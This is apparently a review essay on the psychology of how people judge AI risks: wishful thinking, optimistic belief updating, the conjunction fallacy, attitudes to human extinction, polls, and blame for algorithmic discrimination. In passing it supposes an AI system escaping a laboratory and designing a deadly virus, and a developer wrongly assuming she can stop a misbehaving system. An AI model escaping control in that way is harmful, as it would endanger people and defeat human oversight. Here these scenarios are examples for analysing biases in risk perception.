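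Wishful thinking could be stronger about AI than it was in these experiments, for two reasons. First, people have more room for wishful thinking when the evidence is open to interpretation, as much of the news about AI is. In one of the seven experiments, a prize made participants more optimistic about a contestant only after they had seen that contestant win the first round. Second, Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people may restrain their optimism when they will soon find out whether they were right, and nobody can check a forecast about 2040 for many years.

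Checking may not help much, however. Massey and colleagues (2011) followed sports fans throughout a season, rewarded them for accuracy and gave them extensive feedback. The fans were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. Massey and colleagues point out that experience can also give people more material to justify the prediction they prefer.

### Is good news more persuasive than bad news?

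The claim that people learn more from good news comes largely from the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues. In their standard experiment, participants estimate their own chance of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or a serious illness. They then see how common each one is among people like them and estimate their chance again. Someone who guessed 40% and learns that the figure is 30% has received good news, while someone who guessed 20% has received bad news. In many such studies, participants moved their estimates further towards the figure they saw after good news than after bad news.

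*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) argues that this pattern is a statistical artefact. One of its objections is that the experiments can count good news as bad. Suppose a woman thinks that people like her have a 40% risk of being robbed, but that her own risk is 10% because she lives in a quiet village. She then learns that the risk for people like her is 30%. Robbery is rarer than she thought, so she sensibly lowers her own estimate a little. But the experiment counts the 30% figure as bad news because it is higher than 10%, so the researchers record that she resisted bad news.

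Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reply that such cases are few, and that two earlier studies still found the asymmetry after sorting the news by participants' prior beliefs about people in general. But the problem may sometimes be larger, since a quarter of the cases in their later experiment on neutral events could have fallen into the other category.

Shah and colleagues also tested pleasant events and found that people learned more from bad news, which should not have happened if motivated optimism caused the original result. Garrett and Sharot trace this opposite pattern to the list of events, most of which were rare. A list like that can make people look biased when they are not. Suppose an event has a true frequency of 20%, and people's first guesses are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Those who guess too high are wrong by 40 points on average, and those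 who guess too low by only 10. If everyone then moves halfway to the truth, the first group moves 20 points and the second 5. The people who guessed too high get good news if the event is an illness, which makes people overall look optimistic, and bad news if the event is pleasant, which makes them look pessimistic.

Garrett and Sharot removed this problem by running a new experiment with everyday events whose frequencies centred on 50%. For unpleasant events, the 142 participants changed their estimates by 10.66 points after good news and 6.62 points after bad news. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.71 and 7.79. The researchers had excluded 56 people whose answers suggested depression. This made the sample somewhat more cheerful than the general population, which matters because earlier research found no optimistic asymmetry in people with depression.

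Researchers continued to dispute whether people really update their beliefs more after good news than after bad. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, about which nobody has a reason to be optimistic, which would mean that the method itself produces the pattern. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tested 100 people on events such as buying laundry detergent and found no asymmetry. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* compared real participants with simulated ones that followed the rules of probability and had no wishes, and only the real participants favoured good news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* instead emphasises how little people change their minds in general, compared with what the rules of probability require.

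People probably respond somewhat more to good news than to bad news about their own chances of misfortune, though the size of this bias depends on how researchers measure it. The bias can also change with circumstances. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compared 58 people tested outside the pandemic with 65 tested during it, and the bias was weaker in the second group. It may also be weaker in people who feel threatened by AI.

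It is less clear whether the asymmetry extends to risks to a whole society. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias*, found that participants' prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry in their estimates for the population, but not in their estimates for themselves. The experiment by Efendic and colleagues showed no sign of the asymmetry, since reading that a technology was dangerous changed people's view of its benefits at least as much as reading that it was safe.

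### Do people expect the AI they want?

In the two surveys by Brauner and colleagues, people rated scenarios about AI in ten years' time. This allows a rough test of wishful thinking. If people expect what they want, those who view the scenarios more positively should also think them more likely.

Among the German public, the correlation between a person's average expectancy and average valence was 0.039 (95% CI −0.02 to 0.10), which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the academic AI experts it was 0.393 (95% CI 0.23 to 0.54). The intervals are far apart, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Comparing scenarios instead of people shows a similar difference, with correlations of 0.054 for the public and 0.272 for the experts. Although people seldom accuse experts of wishful thinking, the experts are the group that shows the pattern it predicts.

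The experts may be wishful thinkers, but the correlation has several other possible causes. Causation could run the other way, if researchers who expect AI to succeed learn to look forward to it, much as some voters come to support the candidate they expect to win. Knowledge could also produce the correlation, since an expert who has seen a program find tumours that doctors missed has reason to think that AI diagnosis is both likely and good.

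Experts also have some control over the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl leave such cases out of their review because a runner who badly wants to win will train harder, and so is more likely to win. A researcher who wants AI to improve people's health may be working on exactly that, and may know that many colleagues are too. One researcher's effort changes little, but many researchers who want the same outcome can bring it about together.

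The near-zero figure for the public doesn't rule out wishful thinking either. People who expected more from AI saw both more benefit and more risk in it, and these two tendencies nearly cancel out in their overall opinion. Among the experts, expectancy was associated with benefit (0.401) but only weakly with risk (0.144). Some members of the public may also think an outcome likely because it frightens them, which could hide wishful thinking in others.

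Whatever causes these correlations, wishes do not dominate expectations in either group. Of the 71 scenarios, both the experts and the public most disliked the misuse of AI by criminals. Yet the experts thought it the most likely, and the public thought it the second most likely, after self-driving cars.

To test for desirability bias directly, researchers would have to change how much people want an AI development without changing what they know about it. For example, they could promise half the participants a prize if an AI system passes a certain test by the end of the year, then ask everyone how likely it is to pass.

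### Other people's jobs

The clearest sign of optimism in the German survey is in the answers about work. On a scale from −1 to +1, the public's average expectancy was 0.457 for "AI destroys many jobs" but −0.178 for "AI threatens my professional future". Participants disliked both prospects but, on average, expected only the first, which would mostly affect other people. The American survey by Eom and colleagues found a similar gap between the risk people see to society and the risk they see to themselves.

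These answers can all be correct. If AI eliminates 10% of jobs, many jobs will be lost, but nine out of ten workers who thought their own job was safe will have been right. Retired people have no job to lose. A risk to society also includes harm to everybody else, so it is natural to rate it higher than the risk to oneself.

Asking people for probabilities would let researchers detect a bias. Suppose 1,000 workers each estimate the chance that AI will eliminate their own job within five years, and the average answer is 4%. If 100 of them lose their jobs to AI in that time, the group was too optimistic, because its estimates implied only 40 losses. Researchers still could not tell which workers had been unreasonable. They would also have to wait five years, and by then the results would mostly reflect how people thought about an earlier generation of AI.

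The research on updating suggests how such a bias could arise. If a bookkeeper responds more to good news than to bad news about her own prospects, but equally to both about bookkeepers in general, she will gradually become more optimistic about her own job than about the profession. Researchers could test this with the standard experiment by telling workers how many people in their occupation have lost work to AI.

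Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, looked for denial more directly by interviewing 13 people from finance, technology, public administration and other fields. They expected participants to deny the risks of AI because they were optimistic and drawn to its benefits. They did find some optimism about jobs. One participant expected AI mainly to benefit their work and saw no significant risk in it. Meier and colleagues count this as optimism bias, but they had no independent estimate of how safe the job was, and the participant may have been right.

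Most participants acknowledged the risks of AI. They mentioned manipulation, lost privacy and lost jobs, but felt they could do nothing about them. Before they read anything, their average agreement that AI poses significant risks to privacy was 7.92 out of 10. They also took bad news seriously. After each read an imaginary scenario in which AI caused a crisis, average agreement that AI is good for humanity fell from 4.67 to 3.33.

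The thirteen participants were chosen for convenience, so the results cannot be generalized to other people. Without a control group, it is hard to know how much of the change came from the scenario. Participants may also have said what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. None of the scenarios described AI going well, so the study cannot show whether a positive scenario would have changed their views more.

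### Science fiction fans

According to Laakasuo and colleagues, people who enjoy science fiction have more positive attitudes towards robots, whether it portrays robots favourably, as in *Star Trek*, or unfavourably, as in *The Terminator*. They cite this to support the idea that extreme scenarios of wish fulfilment make people less cautious.

The four studies they cite are a narrow basis for this claim. All come from their own research group, and going by their titles, one is about sex robots, one about technology that enhances the brain, and two about uploading a human mind to a computer. These may be some evidence of fans' openness to strange technologies, but studying opinions about mind uploading doesn't measure opinions about robots, let alone about a program that screens job applicants.

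The direction of causation is also unclear. A teenager may watch *Star Trek* and *The Terminator* because she already likes robots. Many fans enjoy both hopeful and bleak stories, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. An experiment could avoid these problems by randomly assigning people to watch a hopeful film about robots, a bleak one, or something without robots.

Even if the claim is true, it fits poorly with the argument it is meant to support. *The Terminator* is about machines that try to exterminate humanity, so if it makes viewers like robots as much as *Star Trek* does, hope is probably not the reason. Familiarity would be a simpler explanation, since someone who has spent hundreds of hours watching fictional robots may find real ones less strange.

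### Waiting for AI to solve the problem

Laakasuo and colleagues also worry that hope for future technology can make people passive. Someone who expects rapid medical advances may not bother to exercise, and someone who expects an automated society may not learn a marketable skill. They see the same danger when societies rely on emerging technologies to deal with climate change or growing energy demand.

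Hope and optimism could have different effects. According to a review from the John Templeton Foundation (2020), an optimist is confident of success, but a hopeful person need not be. The father of the sick girl can hope for a cure while thinking it unlikely, so he still has good reason to look for other treatments. He is more likely to stop looking if he is confident that the cure is coming.

Waiting is sometimes reasonable. Imagine that regular exercise would lower a man's risk of heart disease by 10 percentage points, and that he thinks there is a 50% chance that a new drug will soon give him the same protection without it. The expected benefit of exercising falls to

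10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 percentage points

This may still be worth the effort. If wishful thinking leads him to put the chance of the drug at 95%, the expected benefit falls to half a point, and he may well decide not to exercise. His mistake is in the estimate, and his decision follows sensibly from it unless he has forgotten that exercise would also do him good in the meantime.

There is less evidence on how wishful thinking affects people's actions than on how it affects their predictions. *Behaving Optimistically* reports five experiments that varied how desirable an uncertain outcome was and then measured how people prepared for it. It concludes that desirability can bias preparation as well as stated expectations. However, the participants could not influence the outcomes, whereas people can change their own health risks by exercising and countries can affect the climate by cutting emissions.

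People's failure to act on the risks of AI is also weak evidence that they are hopeful. The people Meier and colleagues interviewed did little about these risks, but they said this was because they were powerless, and one asked why anyone should make the effort. A person may stay home on election day because he expects AI to solve everything or because he thinks nothing can stop it. Telling the optimist that his hopes are exaggerated might get him to vote, but the fatalist needs a reason to believe that his vote would make a difference.

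## How people judge the risk of an AI catastrophe

The seriousness of a danger depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be, but people often answer questions about "risk" or "worry" without separating the two. Suppose a plumber and a nurse both tell a pollster that they are very worried about AI. The plumber thinks AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people, while the nurse thinks it has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion of us. Multiplying chance by deaths gives 300,000 expected deaths for the plumber and 80 million for the nurse.

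The nurse is worried about an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Experts disagree about how large this risk is, so nobody can say for certain whether the public's estimates are right. Psychologists can still look for habits of thought that would distort an estimate whatever the true figure is.

### No case to remember

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early account of how it might mislead people about threats to all of humanity. He describes research from the 1970s in which people thought that accidents kill as many people as disease, although disease kills about 16 times as many. Their errors correlated strongly with how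 often two newspapers reported each kind of death (0.85 for one newspaper and 0.89 for the other).

Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can recall one. His closest evidence is about floods. People refuse flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidises it, and a 1962 study found that they seemed to treat recent floods as an upper limit on the damage they needed to worry about. Dams can make this worse by stopping small floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, so a rare large flood can do enough harm to raise the average yearly damage.

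Someone whose worst experience of AI is a chatbot that invented a book title may likewise judge how bad AI can get by that experience. But AI differs from floods in that millions of people have watched machines exterminate humanity in films. Those scenes may come to mind as easily as real events, which could push estimates of the risk up instead. The availability heuristic therefore predicts too little fear if people draw on experience and too much if they draw on fiction, so it predicts very little about AI until researchers find out which people use.

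Ease of recall may help explain what people fear most. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own. CBS News also found more worry about human misuse than about AI acting on its own. People can easily think of someone who used a technology to hurt others, but few can think of a machine that set out to do so. Greater worry about human misuse could also be reasonable, since such misuse is already happening.

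### Stories with too much detail

People often find a story more convincing when a detail is added, even though the detail can only make the story less probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion is only one of many possible reasons for a suspension.

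A study of business students about to visit Bangkok found a similar pattern. On average, they would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip. They would pay least for the whole-trip policy, even though it included both flights, presumably because it is easier to picture a bomb on a particular plane.

By the same mechanism, a film-like story in which an AI system escapes from a laboratory and designs a deadly virus may seem more probable than the bare statement that AI will cause our extinction somehow. This would inflate people's estimates. Detailed reassurance can deflate them in the same way, as Yudkowsky points out. Suppose an engineer says that AI is safe because of five separate safeguards, and that all five have to work. If each has a 90% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that all of them work is

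0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Her list sounds thorough, but it leaves a 41% chance of failure.

People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%. Yudkowsky regards extinction within a century as this kind of event, because any one of several causes would be enough.

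It is less clear that extinction by AI alone is like this. There may be many ways for it to happen, but each requires a chain of events. Somebody has to build a powerful enough system, the system has to do something deadly, and everyone else has to fail to stop it. If each of these events has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 12.5%. People who think mainly of the many routes will therefore give higher estimates than people who think mainly of the events one route requires. Both groups can reason without any fallacy, so we cannot tell from the psychology whose estimate is closer to the truth.

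### When a small chance matters

People often treat a small chance as if it were zero, partly because experience seems to confirm it. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. Its average result is a loss:

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.20

If an investment has a 2% chance of a loss each time, a trader who buys it 30 times has a 55% chance of never seeing the loss (0.98 to the power of 30), and he may well conclude that it is safe. People also overestimate some small risks. In research on causes of death, they greatly overestimated the rare ones. Perhaps people overrate a small chance when the news has made it vivid and ignore it otherwise.

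In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) proposes the rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. An early human who retreats from every rustle in the grass is following this rule.

| Damage from the accident | The precaution is worth it if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| €10 million | 10% |
| €1 billion | 0.1% |
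| €1 trillion | 1 in 1 million |

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the cold weather. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Price thinks that AI should meet a much stricter standard because everyone's life is at stake, and he suggests commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk per flight is

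3 ÷ (100,000 × 365) = about 1 in 12 million

Price rounds this limit to 1 in 10 million. Even at that level, a risk of killing all 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths. Someone who dismisses extinction by AI because its chance is "only" 1 in 1,000 tolerates a risk 10,000 times greater than Price's limit.

The comparison is loose because it is unclear what in AI corresponds to one flight. If companies release 1,000 powerful systems, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000.

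Price argues against a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that wrongly dismissing the danger would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it, so the heavier burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it, as it does on the prosecution in a criminal trial. He replies to the objection that nobody has reliable statistics on AI catastrophes by saying that risk managers usually have to work with rough expert judgement, and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either.

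A harder objection, known as "Pascal's mugging" after Pascal's Wager, is that anyone could stop any project by inventing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. Price considers this reasonable, but answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who warn of the danger, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny. That seems right, but it means the principle depends on those experts being worth listening to, which it cannot itself show. Precautions can also lead to deaths, for example by delaying a medicine that AI would have discovered. The principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but a weaker reason to deal with it in any particular way.

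### A list of biases that replicated

Many well-known findings in psychology have not held up when other researchers repeated the experiments. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch listed biases that had held up well and that he considered obviously relevant to AI. He was thinking mainly of developers, who might release a system without realising how powerful it is or that it would endanger human survival.

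| Bias | How it could mislead a developer |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overrating one's own influence on success) | She assumes she can stop the system if it misbehaves |
| Scope insensitivity | She treats a threat to billions much like a threat to thousands |
| Escalation of commitment (continuing a failing project because of what it has already cost) | She keeps a dangerous design because her team has spent years on it |
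| Mere-exposure effect (liking something more after meeting it often) | She trusts the system because she works with it every day |
| Optimism bias | She thinks that other companies' systems are the dangerous ones |

Critch cites a review of 53 experiments on the illusion of control and another of 208 experiments on mere exposure. Both reviews were published in the last century, before preregistration was common, and journals have always been more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. Despite their number, these published results are therefore weaker evidence than a new replication would be.

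Critch's list is also one-sided. Four of the five biases would mostly make developers too confident, though he says the fifth, scope insensitivity, can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a risk. He chose that focus because he did not think exaggerated fear was holding AI back. The list cannot show that people underestimate the danger on balance, because someone else could compile an equally credible list of biases that lead people to exaggerate it.

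Findings about developers may not apply to the public either. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the users were not simply more anxious people. They may have been more interested in AI and so have read more about its dangers. Any calming effect of familiarity with AI was too weak to show in these results.

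### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

A person can estimate the chance of a catastrophe well and still misjudge how bad it would be. Scope insensitivity means caring little or no more as the number of people harmed grows. For example, a woman who would give €20 to protect 2,000 people from a flood might give only €22 to protect 200,000.

Yudkowsky notes that the worst catastrophes in written history killed tens of millions of people, and suggests that people enter a "different mode of thinking" when they consider much larger numbers of deaths. Someone who would never hurt a child may hear about human extinction and say that perhaps our species does not deserve to survive.

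Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to study how people think about extinction. They asked British participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked this group which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to everybody dead.

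Whether killing 80% of people is a greater loss than going from there to extinction depends on whose lives count. In a world of 8 billion, the first loss is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is another 1.6 billion. If only people alive now matter, the first is four times as bad. But humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members, whereas extinction also prevents every future life. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be at least 10 million billion future lives, about six million times the extra 1.6 billion deaths. Parfit thought the second loss was greater and expected most people to disagree.

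Only 23% of the British participants who gave the usual ranking thought the step to extinction was worse. Schubert and colleagues gave other participants altered versions of the question and repeated the study in the United States. The table shows the share who thought the step to extinction was worse.

| Version of the question | British | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
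| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A text asks participants to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The survivors' descendants enjoy a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend not to think about the future unless reminded of it. The zebra and sterilisation versions support the first claim because they make the immediate suffering less prominent, though the American difference for sterilisation could be due to chance. The reminder about long-term consequences supports the second.

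The utopia version is harder to interpret because it changed several things at once. Participants read that humanity would recover, which those in the original version might have doubted, and that extinction would mean the loss of all human knowledge and culture. The reminder may also have worked partly as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

People who gave the majority answer were not showing scope insensitivity in the usual sense, because someone who counts only the living and says that 6.4 billion deaths are worse than 1.6 billion is attending to the numbers. That answer is an error only if the loss of future people is a great harm, and philosophers disagree about whether it is. The best evidence that some people would change their minds on reflection is that those who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad. In a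 small sample of people who named existential risk as their most important cause, 86% chose the step to extinction in the original version.

### Extinction against healthcare and schools

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but they do not want governments to make preventing it their top priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans and Chinese people about extinction from any cause. About two thirds of the Americans said it would be bad if it happened within 100 years, and about a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad. Only 6% or 7% called it good, so the attitude Yudkowsky describes is rare.

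The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, although the difference could be due to chance. Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States, which amounts to 2.4 billion expected deaths, and 40% in China.

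When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Its average rank was 5.3, but respondents disagreed a lot. The standard deviation was 2.73, compared with 2.29 if everyone had assigned it a rank at random, which means many people must have put extinction near the top or the bottom. In another of these surveys, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, but it is easy to agree with such a statement when no other priority has to be ranked lower.

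Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, half of 1,000 participants first considered a threat that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They then answered the same question about a threat to the whole world. Considering the city first lowered the median answer for the world from 20% to 9.5%, which suggests that people respond better to scale when they have something to compare it with. But it didn't measurably change how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and addressing issues such as healthcare.

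Another experiment taught participants to multiply the probability of an outcome by its size. Most learned the method, but it did not change their priorities or how likely extinction would have to be for them to put it first. The training did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. This suggests that some high estimates in surveys may come from people who have not thought much about what a percentage means.

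Ranking healthcare above preventing extinction is not necessarily a mistake, even for someone who cares only about expected deaths, because the better choice depends on how much the money would achieve. Suppose €1 billion could save 10,000 patients. Healthcare would be the better choice if the same money reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, which would prevent 800 expected deaths, but not if it reduced the risk by 1 in 10,000, which would prevent 800,000. In one survey, 92% of Americans agreed that humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly, but a slight reduction could mean either of these. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that some people may also think we owe more to those who are suffering now.

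### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think people should not worry about extinction from AI because it draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls this the distraction hypothesis and tests it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

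Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style uniform. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

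The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted upwards because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a probability below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
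| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
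| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the other ratings should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. That fall, in May, was close to statistically significant, but it did not reappear in the larger experiment in June. A rough calculation from the published figures gives the June result a 95% interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a large fall is unlikely. The other ratings rose slightly, as we would expect if bad news about AI makes all its dangers look a little worse, but most of these rises could be due to chance.

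The experiments provide less evidence about the critics' other worry, that concern about extinction takes up money and politicians' time. Participants can rate both dangers highly, but a parliament has to divide its limited time between bills. Reading a few headlines once may also have less effect than months of coverage.

Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two about equally. This looks like scope insensitivity, since almost nobody would say on reflection that misinformation is as bad as the end of humanity. The rating scale may partly explain the result, because someone who has already given job losses 8 out of 10 has only two points left for extinction.

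Other research supports the finding that people worry most about familiar harms. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. reports that 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025, after reading a description of each. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Superintelligence ranked 13th, although its description warned of the end of all life on earth. Its exact rank means little, because the concerns below the top three had similar ratings, except for AI suffering, which was last by a clear margin.

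### What the polls measure

Depending on the question, between a quarter and three quarters of Americans seem to fear that AI will wipe out humanity. A Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 produced one of the highest figures. In a Politico survey from the same month, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. ABC News asked in October about a "high risk" of extinction and got a much lower figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey from May and June in which registered voters were asked whether extinction by AI was likely. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes a survey in which 300 people were asked, with no mention of AI, to list three possible causes of human extinction.

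| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Blaze (Politico survey) | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| ABC News | A high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| Jain | Likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Named AI, robots or computers without prompting | 24% |

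The same public can give all of these answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well be concerned about it and call the risk moderate, but would not call extinction likely. Whether they call 5% a "high risk" depends on whether they are thinking of how likely extinction is or how bad it would be. The word "concerned" mixes probability and severity even more, so the highest figure is the hardest to interpret. The unprompted question instead measures whether AI comes to mind when people think about extinction.

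Naming a particular cause may also raise the figure, as it did for terrorism insurance. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of Americans were concerned in March 2026 that a technology would end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned when asked about AI in particular that September. AI is only one technology, so concern about technology in general should be at least as high. Alarming news between the two surveys may explain part of the gap. But news alone does not easily explain why only liberals have become more worried since 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI.

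Voters who say that AI is likely to cause human extinction are also hardly more likely than voters in general to treat AI as an important issue. In the survey that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 25% thought so but did not name AI as one of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name AI. They make up about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, while 6% of all voters named AI. Some of those who did not name it may have thought that extinction was centuries away or that nobody could prevent it. Others may have ticked "likely" to express a general dislike of AI.

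The format of the answer can greatly affect people's estimates of AI risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked members of the public for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. A person who thinks that something is extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole percentage. If she sees odds of 1 in 300,000 for an asteroid strike on the same page, she realises how much smaller a number can be. A fall of that size would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million. This would move the estimate from half a million times the limit that Price takes from aviation to half of that limit.

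## Blame, self-interest and group loyalty

People can agree on how likely and how bad an AI accident would be but still disagree about who would be to blame. Laakasuo and colleagues think that machines distort this judgement. They cite research in which people found killing one person to save another more acceptable when the killer pushed a button or pulled the rope of a guillotine than when he strangled the victim with his hands. They expect a similar effect with self-driving cars, because a device between a person and a death makes the person seem less involved.

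### The doctrine of double effect

Laakasuo and colleagues call this tendency the doctrine of double effect, but philosophers use that name for a principle about harms that people foresee without intending them. In its traditional form, the doctrine permits an act with both a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person intends only the good effect.
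3. The bad effect is not the means of achieving the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Suppose a doctor gives a dying man enough morphine to stop his pain, knowing that it may shorten his life. The doctrine of double effect permits this, because the drug would relieve his pain even if he lived just as long. It forbids her to kill him for organs that could save five other patients, because his death would be the means of saving them.

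In both the guillotine case and the strangling case, the killer intends the victim's death and uses it to save someone else, so the doctrine condemns both killings. The cases differ only in how directly the killer acts. Someone can therefore dismiss the preference for the guillotine as a bias and still accept the doctrine.

Many philosophers defend the doctrine, often arguing that using a person's death is worse than accepting it as a side effect. Critics reply that the victim dies either way. Laakasuo and colleagues quote one critic, the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, who considers the defenders' method biased and deeply flawed, but they decline to comment on the dispute. Yet to call the doctrine a bias is to side with the critics, because following it is an error only if intentions make no difference to whether an act is right.

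A company that sells self-driving cars knows the cars will kill some people, but it neither intends those deaths nor needs them. The doctrine of double effect could permit the sales if the cars save enough lives. It would not permit the company to run people over on purpose to collect crash data, even if the data later saved more people than the company killed.

Laakasuo and colleagues also warn of a "responsibility gap". After a fatal crash with a human driver, it is fairly easy to work out who was responsible. If the car drove itself, the blame could fall on the programmers, the manufacturer or society in general. They predict, without offering data, that the company will get off with a fine and the victim's family will be left with a lasting sense of injustice. Sometimes several people do share the blame, as when an engineer skips a safety test because her manager told her to.

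### Outrage at hiring programs

The best evidence that people assign less blame when a machine makes a decision comes from experiments on discrimination. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told 770 Americans about a technology company that hired almost no women as software engineers. Half read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women's applications low ratings, and half read that a self-learning program had done so. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage at the discrimination was 73 when a human was responsible and 61 when a program was.

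The researchers had stopped at 240 participants and found a difference that could have been due to chance, so they recruited more. Looking at the results before adding participants makes a false positive more likely, but the final difference is far too large for that to explain. Five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination also found less outrage at programs. In the largest, with 1,503 people in the UK, the effect was smaller (0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.42).

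The effect is less clear when people judge the company instead of the discrimination. In another experiment, participants learned who screened the applications before they learned that the screening had discriminated against women.

| Outrage at the company (0–100) | Human screener | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning of the discrimination | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| After learning of it | 60.2 | 64.5 |
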